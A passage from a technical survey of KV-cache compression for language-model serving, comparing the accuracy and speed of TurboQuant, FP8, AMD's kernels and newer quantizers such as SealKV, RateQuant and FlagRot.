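Most of the accuracy loss occurred between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. Kurtić and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate with length. Another possible explanation is that a longer conversation contains more tokens that could outscore the right one, even if the typical error stays the same.

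Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct lost less accuracy. Kurtić and colleagues tested it only up to 64,000 tokens because even the uncompressed model scored below 10% at 128,000. The k8v4 and 4bit_nc formats both scored about 52%, compared with 50.3% for 3bit_nc and 48.6% for k3v4_nc. At 64,000 tokens the gap widened to as much as 8 points. k3v4_nc came last even though it stores the values more precisely than 3bit_nc. This is most likely noise, which suggests that differences of a point or two in these results don't mean much.

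### Reasoning with a compressed cache

The other four benchmarks require long outputs. AIME25 has 30 problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 math problems that are generally easier. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench has programming problems. Kurtić and colleagues ran AIME25 and LiveCodeBench ten times each and the other two five times each. They used the sampling settings recommended by each model's developer, which make token selection partly random, as in normal use.

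On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a version trained to reason at length, FP8 and k8v4 kept more than 98% of the uncompressed accuracy and 4bit_nc kept 96%. Both formats with 3-bit keys lost about 20 points on the hardest benchmarks, AIME25 and LiveCodeBench, but only about 4 on MATH500. A moderately difficult benchmark would therefore have made 3-bit keys look nearly harmless, much as LongBench does.

MiniMax-M2.7, which has more than 200 billion parameters, was again more robust. It kept over 99% of its accuracy with FP8 and k8v4, but lost up to about 8 points with 3-bit keys on the same two benchmarks. That loss is still far too large for a method promoted as having no effect on accuracy.

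Kurtić and colleagues report that 4bit_nc lowers scores by 1 to 4 points on most benchmarks. Losses this small are hard to measure. AIME25 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and for a model that solves 85% of them, the standard error of the difference between two ten-run averages could be nearly 3 points. A loss of 20 points, or six problems, is much larger than that error. The evidence for a loss of accuracy at 4 bits comes from repeated drops across several benchmarks and models rather than the size of any one drop.

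They advise using FP8 by default, considering 4bit_nc where memory is very short, and avoiding 3-bit keys unless they have been carefully tested. The case against the TurboQuant formats is partly about speed. On accuracy alone, 4bit_nc comes fairly close to FP8.

### How far vLLM's formats differ from the paper

The study tested vLLM's adaptation of TurboQuant, which gives outlier channels no extra bits. The adaptation also includes the changes described earlier: a Hadamard transform, no QJL, norm correction, evenly spaced levels for values, and four uncompressed layers.

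Some of these changes should improve accuracy. The uncompressed layers and the norm correction are meant to, and the tests described earlier suggest that leaving out QJL also helps. But the even spacing makes 3-bit values somewhat less accurate than the paper's codebook would. The most important omission is probably the channel split, which can more than halve the error in a key with strong outlier channels.

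The study therefore provides little evidence about the paper's claim of "quality neutrality" at 3.5 bits. The format closest in size is k3v4_nc, at 3.69 bits per number, but it uses its additional bits for the values. Its keys get 3 bits per coordinate plus a length, whereas Google's 3.5-bit setting gives the outlier channels at least 4. Since keys turned out to be much more sensitive than values, k3v4_nc's results are a poor guide to that setting's accuracy.

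The study is more directly relevant to the March 2026 post, which claims that TurboQuant can compress the cache to 3 bits without losing accuracy. vLLM's 3-bit keys follow the first stage of the published method fairly closely, and models using them lost a lot of accuracy on long conversations and hard problems. Google's claim might still hold for the post's benchmarks, none of which involves long reasoning, but not for language models in general.

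A bug in vLLM's code could also have lowered the scores, as happened in several early implementations of the correction, but it is unlikely to explain the whole loss. *RateQuant* reports a jump in perplexity between 3.5 and 3 bits, which suggests a similar threshold, as does AMD's preference for 4 bits.

### Missing code

These discrepancies would be easy to resolve if Google published the code that produced its tables. Su and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that TurboQuant had no official code release, and Khalaf and colleagues wrote the same in August. Gao and colleagues, however, refer to a "released implementation", with which they could not reproduce several of the paper's results. They may mean material that accompanied the conference submission. The results they could not reproduce concern running time and search accuracy, so they are not evidence about the cache.

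Without official code, each group has filled in the missing details differently, so the name TurboQuant now refers to several different quantizers. A paper that reports beating TurboQuant may have tested a version that differs substantially from Google's.

Dettmers (2026), a quantization researcher whose work on 8-bit arithmetic the TurboQuant paper cites, wrote on social media in May that they and other researchers "cannot replicate the TurboQuant paper". Dettmers asked others to stop using the method as a benchmark, but gave no numbers and didn't say which results failed to replicate. The post therefore adds little to the published tests beyond showing that many researchers have had the same difficulty.

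*The Weekly Kaitchup* mentions an independent implementation that matched the TurboQuant paper's mean-squared errors at 3 and 4 bits, and Ann and colleagues' recomputed values also agree with them apart from rounding. But others have failed to reproduce, from the paper's description, the accuracy of language models at the fractional bit-widths, which depends on the unpublished rule for choosing outlier channels. Zandieh and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly on this point.

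## The effect on speed

In the March 2026 post, Google reported a speedup of up to eight times, but only for computing attention scores and only compared with 32-bit keys. In vLLM's tests, each token took longer to generate with TurboQuant than with an uncompressed cache. TurboQuant can still speed up a server whose GPUs lack the memory for all the caches it needs, but FP8 often gives much of the same benefit with smaller drawbacks.

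### The eightfold figure

Zandieh and colleagues write in the post that computing attention scores (which they call attention logits) on an H100 is up to 8 times as fast with 4-bit TurboQuant as with unquantized 32-bit keys. Their baseline was written in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing. The measurement excludes softmax, the weighted sum of the values, and everything the model does outside attention.

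The 8x speedup matches the ratio of the bits read, 32/4. If reading the keys is the bottleneck in both cases, the speedup can't exceed this ratio, and it can only be that high if dequantization adds almost no time. However, caches normally use 16 bits per number, so the relevant ratio is 4, or 2 when the comparison is with an FP8 cache.

The figure appears only in the post. The April 2025 paper by Zandieh and colleagues reports no attention speeds, and its only timings are for quantizing vectors for search. The post also claims a faster runtime than the original models and "negligible runtime overhead", but gives no timings for a whole model.

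In its headline on the post, VentureBeat said TurboQuant speeds up AI memory eightfold and cuts costs by 50%. Users and operators would not see gains of that size, because computing attention scores is only part of generating a token.

### From attention scores to whole tokens

Suppose reading the cache takes 30% of the time for one generation step, and compression makes that part four times as fast. The other 70% stays the same, so the step takes 0.70 + 0.30/4 = 0.775 of its former time, which makes it about 1.3 times as fast. Even if reading the cache took no time, the step would be only 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times as fast. If only the keys became faster to read, as in Google's measurement, it would be about 1.13 times as fast.

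The 30% is realistic for a fairly long text. According to the formula that Kübler and colleagues fitted for Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, reading the cache takes 30% of the time per token at about 63,000 tokens. At the model's full length of 131,072 tokens it takes 47%, and reading the cache four times faster would make the whole step about 1.5 times as fast. At 1,000 tokens it takes less than 1%, so a single user would gain almost nothing. The share is larger when a server handles many requests together.

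All of these figures assume that dequantization is free.

### Dequantization inside an attention kernel

The simplest way to use a compressed cache is to run one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) to turn the whole cache back into 16-bit numbers and a second one to compute attention. But for each number, the GPU then reads 4 bits, writes 16 and reads those 16 again, which makes 36 bits of memory traffic, more than twice as much as with an uncompressed cache.

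Fast implementations therefore combine the two in one kernel, which never writes the reconstructed vectors to main memory. *TurboESM* lists the steps for its own kernel of this type. For 4-bit TurboQuant with rotated keys, an efficient version works as follows:

1. Rotate the query once, before touching the cache.
2. Load the packed indices and lengths for a block of tokens from main memory into the fast memory on the chip.
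3. Split each byte into its two 4-bit indices.
4. Look up each index in the codebook of 16 centroids to get an ordinary number.
5. Take the inner product with the rotated query and multiply it by the key's length, which gives the attention score.
6. Update a running softmax. The kernel keeps the largest score so far, the sum of the exponentials and the weighted sum of the values. When a larger score turns up, it rescales the two sums.
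7. Dequantize the block's values, multiply them by their weights and add them to the running sum.
8. After the last block, divide by the sum of the exponentials. If the values are rotated too, rotate the result back once.

The order of operations greatly affects speed. *TurboESM* reverses the rotation for every key inside the loop. For a key with 128 coordinates, this takes 128 times as many multiplications as the inner product. *ResidualQuant* (2026), a cache quantizer for models that pass each token through the same layers several times, avoids this by keeping the keys and values rotated.

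Steps 3 and 4 remain, and the GPU must do them for every number in the cache each time it generates a token. Modern GPUs have special units for multiplying matrices, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores. These units are fast but accept only certain number formats, which don't include codebook indices, so the unpacking and lookups run on the GPU's slower general-purpose units. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) cites measurements from QServe, an earlier serving system, in which dequantization on those slower units added 20% to 90% to the running time.

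### Why FP8 avoids most of this cost

The matrix units of an H100 can multiply FP8 numbers directly. With an FP8 cache, vLLM also converts the query to FP8 and runs both matrix products of attention (queries with keys, and weights with values) in that format, without unpacking indices or looking up values in a codebook. TurboQuant compresses only the storage, and vLLM converts its numbers back to BF16 for the computation.

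FP8 still has some overhead. Kübler and colleagues found that for Llama-3.1-8B, it becomes faster than BF16 only beyond about 7,000 tokens. The break-even point was about 25,000 tokens in an older version of vLLM. For gpt-oss-20b, a model in which some layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, it was over 700,000 at first. They reduced it to under 8,000 by improving the kernels and leaving those layers in BF16. A format's first implementation can therefore understate how fast the format can be.

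They also measured eight simultaneous requests, each with about 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output. FP8 halved the cache and raised the output of Llama-3.1-8B from 450 to 517 tokens per second, or by 14.9%. The gain in speed can therefore be much smaller than the saving in memory.

### vLLM's measurements

Kurtić and colleagues measured the speed of vLLM's four TurboQuant formats in the same study as their accuracy tests. They used Qwen3-30B on two H100s and Llama-3.3-70B on four. The table gives the range of results across the four formats, relative to BF16.

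| Measurement | TurboQuant, Qwen3-30B | TurboQuant, Llama-3.3-70B | FP8, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 73% to 80% | 66% to 75% | About 100% |
| Added latency | 10% to 60% | 10% to 68% | Little or none |

The throughput test measured how much work the server finished when given 200 prompts. The latency test timed batches of 1 to 64 requests with 1,024 tokens of input and 256 of output. On the Llama model, the slowdown tended to grow with the batch size because more requests mean more cache to dequantize. This is a drawback for a method meant to allow larger batches.

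The 3-bit format had the lowest throughput on both models, although it reads the fewest bytes. Kurtić and colleagues attribute this to its more complicated packing. Two 4-bit indices fill a byte exactly, but 3-bit indices can cross byte boundaries, so the kernel needs more operations to separate them.

TurboQuant could gain little from reading fewer bytes in these tests. In the largest Llama batch, by a rough calculation, the BF16 cache made up about a seventh of the data that the GPUs read at each step, and the weights made up the rest. Longer texts would increase the possible gain, but they would also increase the dequantization work in proportion. The results show that the overhead in vLLM was far from negligible, as *Some Thoughts on the TurboQuant Buzz on Social Media* had warned in March.

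Kurtić and colleagues then sent 300 requests to the Llama model as fast as possible. They recorded the 99th-percentile wait for the first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. It was about 17 seconds with BF16, under 3.5 seconds with every TurboQuant format and about 1.3 seconds with FP8. Once a request had started, TurboQuant took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long per token as BF16, while FP8 was almost twice as fast as BF16.

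On Qwen3-30B, which left more memory free, BF16 had no such queue. TurboQuant only lengthened the waits there, to as much as double.

### Slower tokens and shorter queues

A server has to keep the cache of every request it is working on in memory. When the memory is full, new requests wait until an earlier one finishes. A smaller cache lets the server work on more requests at the same time, which can matter more than the speed of each request.

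An H100 running Llama-3.1-8B has room for three full-length BF16 caches, seven in FP8 or ten in vLLM's 4-bit TurboQuant format. Suppose ten such requests arrive together, and each takes 20 seconds to answer with BF16 or FP8 and 30 seconds with TurboQuant. (This ignores the time for reading the prompts and the slowdown from larger batches.)

| Format | Requests that start at once | Longest wait to start | All ten finished after |
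|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 3 | 60 seconds | 80 seconds |
| FP8 | 7 | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 10 | None | 30 seconds |

With only three requests, BF16 and FP8 would finish after 20 seconds and TurboQuant after 30. TurboQuant finishes first only if the other two formats run out of memory.

In the vLLM burst test, the FP8 cache probably already fit in memory. The 300 requests, at up to 1,536 tokens each, would need up to 151 GB of cache in BF16. Four H100s have 320 GB, but the model's weights take about 140 GB and working buffers take some more, so BF16 would have been slightly short of space. An FP8 cache needs half as much and fits easily. Compressing it further could not shorten the queue, so TurboQuant only added work.

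### AMD's faster kernels

AMD, which sells GPUs in competition with Nvidia, rewrote vLLM's TurboQuant kernel for its own hardware. AMD has a commercial interest in good results, but it explains in detail where the original kernel lost time. The original processed each query head separately, so in models where several query heads share one key, it loaded and dequantized the same key several times.

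AMD added its improvements one at a time and measured the attention kernel after each. These are the cumulative speedups at 32,000 tokens of context.

| Change | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original open-source kernel | 1.0× | 1.0× |
| Process query heads that share a key together | 2.6× | 3.3× |
| Better storage layout, and two numbers per lookup | 2.9× | 3.6× |
| Direct control of the matrix units | 2.9× | 3.7× |
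| More parallel work, and values shared between heads | 3.2× | 4.1× |
| BF16 queries, and matrix units for the values too | 5.5× | 8.5× |
| Wider matrix instructions, with softmax kept in registers | 10.0× | 12.7× |

A byte holds two 4-bit indices and has only 256 possible values, so the double lookup can fetch both centroids at once from a table with 256 entries.

With 64 simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens on MiniMax-M2.5, AMD's best kernel gave the whole server about 3.6 times the throughput of the original. Its throughput was 16% higher than BF16's, while the original seems to have reached only 32% of BF16's. FP8 was still faster, at 38% above BF16. With 8,000-token requests, AMD's kernel reached 95% of BF16's throughput and 88% of FP8's. Much of the slowdown in vLLM's study may therefore come from immature code, though the two studies used different GPUs, models and text lengths.

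In *UltraQuant*, AMD engineers Chakrabarti, Limpus and colleagues (2026) compared attention kernels at 32,000 tokens with a batch size of eight. Their optimized TurboQuant kernel read about half as many bytes as the FP8 kernel but took 2.45 times as long. Codebook lookups had become the bottleneck, so reducing memory traffic no longer helped.

Their alternative, UltraQuant, keeps the rotation for keys but drops the codebook. It rounds each number to FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format whose values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Each group of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two, so each number takes 4.25 bits to store. The matrix units in AMD's newest GPUs read this format directly, and the kernel took only 1.18 times as long as one using FP8.

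UltraQuant scored slightly lower than BF16 and TurboQuant on a set of 100 software repair tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 solved 62 tasks with BF16, 61 with TurboQuant and 59 with UltraQuant, while Qwen3-235B solved 28, 27 and 24. With so few tasks, differences of this size could be due to chance. But UltraQuant does give up the part of TurboQuant that Theorem 1 covers in order to run at a competitive speed.

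### Long conversations with agents

An AI agent sends the model a new request after almost every action, and each request repeats the conversation so far. If the server still holds that conversation's cache, it only has to process the new text. If it has deleted the cache to make room for other users, it must run prefill on the whole conversation again.

AMD tested this case with 100 conversations, 32 of them active at a time. Each conversation had a history of roughly 25,000 tokens and six rounds of short questions and answers. With FP8, the cache held only 5.3% of the text the server needed, and the median wait for the first token was 13.9 seconds. With 4-bit TurboQuant, the cache held 67.7%, and the wait fell to 0.89 seconds. Total throughput rose by 63%, even though TurboQuant has the slower kernel.

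Chakrabarti and colleagues used a more realistic workload, replaying recorded sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. They counted how many requests in a ten-minute period received their first token within 120 seconds.

| Format | MiniMax-M2.5 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 77 | 37 |
| FP8 | 168 | 80 |
| TurboQuant, AMD's kernel | 140 | 131 |
| UltraQuant | 209 | 162 |

TurboQuant clearly beat BF16 on both models, but it beat FP8 on only one of them. The comparison with FP8 depends on whether the FP8 caches fit in GPU memory. In another multi-turn test, FP8 slowed down in the later rounds when the server could use 60% of the GPUs' memory. At 65%, FP8 no longer slowed down, and all the formats performed about equally well. Because the margin is so narrow, the same software can give a seventeenfold improvement or none, and operators have to test it with their actual workload.

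### Moving the cache to main memory

A server can also copy caches it doesn't need from the GPU to the computer's main memory, which is slower but cheaper. Copying a cache back usually takes much less time than recomputing it. In *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache*, Rana, Bao and colleagues (2026) extended LMCache, an open-source program that does this copying, to handle AMD's version of TurboQuant.

One benchmark replayed Claude Code sessions for 20 minutes with 32 simultaneous users and contexts of about 100,000 tokens. TurboQuant and BF16 were given the same amount of GPU memory and 128 GB of main memory. With TurboQuant, the server completed 385 requests, compared with 189 for BF16. The 95th-percentile wait for the first token was 53 seconds instead of 140. The GPUs held 648,000 tokens instead of 201,000, and the server copied 1.94 TB between GPU and main memory instead of 3.30 TB.

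Rana and colleagues restricted GPU memory so that the caches would overflow; their published test script limits the server to 47.5% of it. Caches on real servers also overflow when enough users arrive, so the mechanism is real, but the doubling of completed requests applies to this particular load.

The comparison with FP8 shows the same crossover as the other tests. TurboQuant completed more requests when 17 or 34 GB of main memory was available for caches, because the FP8 caches did not fit. At 68 GB, both sets of caches fit, and FP8 was faster.

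### Newer kernels

TurboQuant's speed depends heavily on the implementation. In October 2026, Bhandari and colleagues timed a single attention layer on an Nvidia A10G, a smaller data-centre GPU. At 8,000 tokens, the TurboQuant code they tested took 0.154 milliseconds, compared with 0.051 milliseconds for uncompressed attention. They note that saving memory can be useful even so, but they did not test a server that was short of memory.

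Other recent work suggests that caches with very few bits can be faster than FP8, at least if their levels are evenly spaced. *FOSCAR* (2026) presents kernels for 2-bit and 4-bit caches on Nvidia's H100 and B200. With evenly spaced levels, a reconstructed number is a scale $s$ times a small integer $n$, plus an offset $z$. If a group of coordinates shares the same two constants, its part of the attention score is

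$$\sum_j q_j\,(s\,n_j + z) = s\sum_j q_j n_j + z\sum_j q_j.$$

The GPU can therefore multiply the query by the small integers first and apply the scale and offset to the result, instead of reconstructing every number. *FOSCAR* reports that its 2-bit kernel beat established BF16 and FP8 kernels at every batch size and context length in its main benchmark. In serving tests with Qwen3-8B, throughput was up to 170% higher than the baselines when contexts were long and the server could reuse most of the cache.

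This shortcut doesn't work for TurboQuant's codebook, because no single scale and offset can produce its unevenly spaced centroids. vLLM's TurboQuant formats already use even spacing for values, so the shortcut could in principle apply to half of the cache. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) also targets the H100 generation, which cannot compute directly with 4-bit floating-point numbers. Huawei claims that *KVarN*, its competing cache quantizer for vLLM, allows three to five times more context with higher throughput than a 16-bit cache.

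### Where TurboQuant is in use

Google does not seem to have said whether it uses TurboQuant in Gemini or any other product. In the March 2026 post, Zandieh and colleagues name the cache "in models like Gemini" as a major application, but they don't say that Gemini uses the method. They come closer to describing a deployment when they write that it allows "our nearest neighbor engines" to work with the efficiency of a 3-bit system, but this concerns vector search, and they don't name a service. TechInformed noted that Google had published no plan for a product rollout.

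Anyone who runs vLLM can turn on TurboQuant with a single setting, and Chakrabarti and colleagues say that vLLM has adopted AMD's optimized kernel. It is unknown how many operators use TurboQuant in production. The database company Qdrant offers a compression scheme based on TurboQuant, according to *Qdrant and TurboQuant compression* (Mellor, 2026), but it compresses vectors for search, so it does not affect how fast a language model generates tokens.

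## Regularities in real caches that rotation ignores

TurboQuant treats every key and value as a vector that could point in any direction. It therefore needs no sample data, compresses each token as soon as it arrives, and works unchanged on a new model. But the vectors in a real cache have patterns, and several newer methods use them to reduce error at the same number of bits. To learn these patterns, the methods must either calibrate on sample text or wait until a block of tokens is complete.

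### An offset shared by neighbouring tokens

*FlagRot* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the keys of many attention heads share a large common offset. One possible cause is a fixed bias vector that some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, add to every key. Position encoding rotates some channel pairs so slowly that neighbouring keys keep nearly the same offset in them.

A rotation cannot remove an offset like this. The table shows two keys with four channels, before and after a small Hadamard transform.

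| | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| First key | (9, 1, −1, 1) | (5, 3, 5, 5) |
| Second key | (7, −1, 1, −1) | (3, 5, 3, 3) |
| Shared offset | (8, 0, 0, 0) | (4, 4, 4, 4) |
| First key minus offset | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, 1) |
| Second key minus offset | (−1, −1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, −1, −1) |

The rotation spreads the 8 evenly over four channels, so neither key has an outlier any more, but it doesn't change the offset's length. The offset accounts for 64 of the keys' average squared length of 68. TurboQuant's expected error is proportional to the squared length, so most of the error comes from storing the offset, which both keys share. Subtracting the offset first would cut the expected error by a factor of 17.

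The gain is smaller in the earlier example of a 128-coordinate key with one coordinate of 20. If the neighbouring tokens also have about 20 in that channel, subtracting the offset lowers the squared length from 527 to about 128. The expected squared error at 2 bits falls from 62 to 15, which is less than the 18 TurboQuant gets at 3 bits without the subtraction. For a block of 128 tokens, storing the offset at 16 bits per channel adds 0.125 bits per number.

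The subtraction doesn't complicate attention much. For a key $k$, an offset $\mu$ and a query $q$,

$$\langle q, k\rangle = \langle q, k-\mu\rangle + \langle q, \mu\rangle.$$

If every token in the cache has the same offset, the last term is the same for all of them and cancels in the softmax. Shao and colleagues note an exception for models that cap their attention scores. If each block has its own offset, the GPU has to add the last term back, but computes it only once per block.

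Shao and colleagues tested subtracting a calibrated mean on twelve models with plain 2-bit rounding, token by token and without rotation. They measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the next-token predictions of the compressed and uncompressed models. The subtraction lowered the average divergence from 0.075 to 0.043. The divergence fell from 0.275 to 0.026 for GLM-4-9B but only from 0.027 to 0.023 for Qwen3.8-27B, so the size of the offset seems to vary a lot between models.

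KIVI's constants for each key channel already account for the offset. *NSNQuant* (Son, Choi and Yoo, 2025) combines rotation with removing the offset. It scales each token's vector to a standard length, subtracts the mean of each channel, and scales again. After a Hadamard transform, the numbers closely follow a normal distribution, so a single codebook works without calibration. *AlignPred* (2026) stores each channel's mean over a group of blocks, uses it to predict the numbers in that channel, and stores the differences.

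### SealKV and trellis coding

SealKV, which Balın published on 1 December 2026, combines the subtraction with a more efficient code. It divides the cache into blocks and compresses ("seals") each one only when all its tokens have arrived. It can then compute the offset from the block itself, so it needs no calibration.

Balın also subtracted the offset for three existing quantizers, which raised their retrieval scores on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B by up to 32 points. The 32-point gain may not be TurboQuant's, but it shows that a shared offset can greatly reduce a quantizer's accuracy on some models.

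SealKV uses a form of trellis-coded quantization. TurboQuant chooses each coordinate's index independently, whereas in a trellis code the values allowed for a coordinate also depend on the bits stored for earlier coordinates. This gives the encoder more values to choose from overall without using more bits per coordinate.

A very small trellis code stores 1 bit per number and uses the last two bits to look up the value:

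- 00 means −1.5
- 01 means 0.5
- 10 means −0.5
- 11 means 1.5

If the previous bit was 0, the next number can be stored as −1.5 or 0.5. If it was 1, the next number can be stored as −0.5 or 1.5. Starting from a bit of 0, the encoder could store the numbers 0.4, 1.3 and −0.6 as follows.

| Number | Previous bit | Allowed values | Value chosen | Bit stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −1.5 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
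| 1.3 | 1 | −0.5 or 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| −0.6 | 1 | −0.5 or 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 0.06. TurboQuant's 1-bit codebook contains only −0.8 and 0.8, measured in standard deviations, and its squared errors for the same numbers would add up to 0.45. The trellis fits these numbers unusually well, and its average gain is much smaller. For normally distributed numbers, TurboQuant's mean squared error is 0.363, and no 1-bit code can achieve less than 0.25.

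The encoder has to look ahead, because taking the nearest allowed value at each step can leave only bad choices for the next number. Suppose the numbers are −0.4 and −1.4, again after a 0. The nearest allowed value to −0.4 is 0.5, but choosing it leaves only −0.5 and 1.5 for the second number, so the total squared error is at least 1.62. Choosing −1.5 for both numbers gives 1.22.

The Viterbi algorithm is the standard way to do this. For each possible combination of recent bits, it keeps the best sequence of choices that ends in that combination. It extends these sequences one number at a time, and when sequences reach the same combination, it keeps only the best. At the end of the block, it chooses the sequence with the smallest total error.

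*MiSTiQ* (2026), another cache quantizer that uses a trellis, gives the general decoding rule. With $k$ new bits per number and a window of the last $L$ bits,

$$u_t = (2^k u_{t-1} \bmod 2^L) + c_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the group of $k$ newly stored bits and $u_t$ is the number that the whole window spells out in binary. The decoder turns $u_t$ into a value with a fixed function and multiplies it by the block's scale. Each number takes only $k$ bits to store, but its value comes from a list of up to $2^L$ entries.

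This rule suits a GPU well. Each number's value depends only on the last $L$ bits, and every number takes the same amount of space, so the GPU can decode any part of a block without decoding the rest. The entropy codes described earlier don't allow this.

Encoding is harder because, with a window of 12 bits, the Viterbi algorithm must keep 4,096 running totals for every number it encodes, and each extra bit doubles that count. *MiSTiQ* reduces the work by keeping only a limited number of the best sequences. Balın shortens the window instead, and reports that this reduces the work of encoding far more than it reduces accuracy.

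By Balın's figures, SealKV is effectively lossless at 3 bits and above. At 2 bits it shrinks the cache by a factor of 6.6, to about 2.4 bits per number including overhead, and loses as little as 0.37 points on Qwen3-14B. In vLLM with 64,000-token contexts, its peak throughput was 2.81 times that of BF16 at 4 bits and 3.44 times at 2 bits. In the vLLM team's own tests of TurboQuant, which used much shorter texts, throughput was lower than BF16's. SealKV's accuracy and speed figures both come from its developer, and the method is too new for much independent testing.

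### Heads that need more bits than others

TurboQuant gives every attention head the same number of bits, although errors in some heads harm the model's predictions much more than errors in others. *RateQuant* keeps the same average bit-width but gives the more sensitive heads more bits.

The method does need calibration. The software runs the model on 16 passages of 512 tokens and measures how strongly the prediction error responds to small changes in each head's keys and values. This takes 1.6 seconds for Qwen3-8B on an H200. If head $i$ has sensitivity $w_i$ and gets $b_i$ bits, and each bit divides the squared error by $\beta$, the aim is to minimize

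$$\sum_i w_i\,\alpha\,\beta^{-b_i}$$

for a fixed average $\bar b$ of the $b_i$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. At the best allocation, a further bit must be equally useful in every head, because otherwise moving a bit from one head to another would lower the total. So $w_i\beta^{-b_i}$ must be the same for all heads, which gives

$$b_i = \bar b + \frac{\ln w_i - \overline{\ln w}}{\ln \beta}.$$

Suppose two heads have sensitivities of 16 and 1, with an average of 3 bits, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$. The formula gives the more sensitive head 4 bits and the other 2. This uses the same storage as giving each head 3 bits, but reduces the total weighted error from 17/64 ≈ 0.27 to 16/256 + 1/16 = 0.125. Real bit-widths must be whole numbers, so the software starts all heads at a minimum and assigns the remaining bits one by one, each to the head where it lowers the weighted error most.

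These are the average perplexities of Qwen3-8B over three random seeds. The uncompressed model scores 9.53.

| Average bits | TurboQuant, same bits for every head | TurboQuant with *RateQuant*'s allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11.82 | 10.62 |
| 3 | 10.92 | 9.92 |
| 3.5 | 10.01 | 9.75 |
| 4 | 9.95 | 9.62 |

At 3 bits, the new allocation removes 72% of the damage and performs slightly better than ordinary TurboQuant at 4 bits. The gain is smaller for the larger Qwen3-32B, whose perplexity at 3 bits falls from 7.85 to 7.68, compared with 7.50 without compression.

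In Qwen3-8B, the most sensitive heads were in the early and late layers. This gives some support to vLLM's much cruder way of distributing bits, which leaves the first and last two layers uncompressed.

*RateQuant* reports these figures using its own implementation of the TurboQuant baseline. It describes the baseline as an "asymmetric" Lloyd-Max quantizer for each token in groups of 128, which suggests that the quantizer stores an offset as well as a scale. The paper doesn't mention the QJL correction or the channel split. Both columns use the same quantizer, though, so the comparison is fair even if neither matches Google's version. A more serious limitation is that *RateQuant* measures perplexity on passages of only 2,048 tokens, from the same collection of Wikipedia articles used for calibration.

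Allocating bits by a poor measure of sensitivity can be worse than allocating them equally. Estimating sensitivity from the size of queries and values instead of from the prediction error gave a perplexity of 10.79 at 3.5 bits, compared with 10.00 for equal allocation with the same random seed.

Mixed bit-widths are also awkward to store. *Block-GTQ* (2026) builds on TurboQuant's MSE version and varies the bit-width within each key. Its implementation stores every index of 1 to 4 bits in a 4-bit slot, so a 2-bit index takes as much memory as a 4-bit one. Saving that memory would require tighter packing, which slowed vLLM's 3-bit format.

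### Keys that rotation makes harder to store

Rotation helps an ordinary quantizer by spreading the magnitude of large coordinates across the others, but it can also create large coordinates. For example, the Hadamard transform turns (1, −1, 1, −1), whose coordinates all have the same magnitude, into (0, 2, 0, 0).

Shao and colleagues published *FlagRot* in November 2026 to deal with this problem. They describe a vector's shape by its crest factor, the largest absolute value divided by the root-mean-square value. For a 32-channel piece of a key, the crest factor is 1 if all the values have the same magnitude and about 5.7 if only one is nonzero. After a Hadamard transform, most pieces end up near 2.2, whatever their original shape.

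With evenly spaced levels, a larger crest factor usually means a larger error, so rotation tends to help pieces whose crest factor starts above about 2.3 and hurt those below. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, rotation increased the error for about two thirds of the flattest tenth of pieces, but only about a sixth of the spikiest tenth. The same key often contains both flat and spiky pieces.

FlagRot cuts each 128-channel key into four pieces. It can store each piece as it is or rotate it separately, or it can rotate the whole key at once. The encoder tries these options and keeps the one with the smallest estimated effect on attention scores. It records its choices in the sign bits of the stored scales, which are otherwise unused because scales are always positive. When a query arrives, the GPU applies the same rotations to it that were used on the keys, so it never has to rotate a key back.

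The estimate needs calibration because it depends on the queries. If an error of 0.4 falls entirely in a channel where queries are close to zero, it does no harm. Rotation could turn it into errors of 0.2 in each of four channels, including one where the queries are large. The squared error would still be 0.16, but the attention scores would change. Shao and colleagues therefore collect typical queries from four passages of 2,048 tokens and use them to weight the errors. In a 2-bit KIVI cache at 3 bits per number, choosing by the weighted error gave a divergence of 0.0123, compared with 0.0191 when choosing by plain squared error and 0.0184 for KIVI without any rotation.

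TurboQuant's expected error doesn't depend on a key's shape, so flat keys aren't a problem for it in quite the same way, but it also doesn't store easy keys more accurately. Shao and colleagues simulated TurboQuant with a Hadamard transform in every layer, leaving the first 4 and the last 128 tokens uncompressed. Adding their selection step before the transform lowered the divergence by 11% at 3 bits, from 0.0114 to 0.0101, for 0.02 extra bits per number. The same step lowered the divergence by 34% in a 2-bit KIVI cache.

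In the same simulation, KIVI had a divergence of 0.0187 at 2.5 bits per number and 0.0037 at 3.5. Interpolating between these suggests that KIVI would have a divergence of about 0.007 at the storage size of 3-bit TurboQuant, which had 0.0114. KIVI's advantage may come partly from the shared offset, which its constants absorb. But the developers of a method based on KIVI ran this simulation, and they did not run TurboQuant on any tasks.

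Selection didn't make a 2-bit cache lossless on the tasks tested. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 73.7 without compression, 62.3 with KIVI at 2.5 bits per number, and 65.2 with FlagRot added to KIVI.

### Scaling both tokens and channels

Huawei's *KVarN* (June 2026) starts from the observation that a few very large errors do most of the damage. In tests on Qwen3-4B, replacing the worst 5% of errors with exact values improved the model's predictions more than fixing the other 95%, even though those made up more of the total squared error. To find the cause, its developers split the squared error of a key $k$ with reconstruction $\tilde k$ into two parts:

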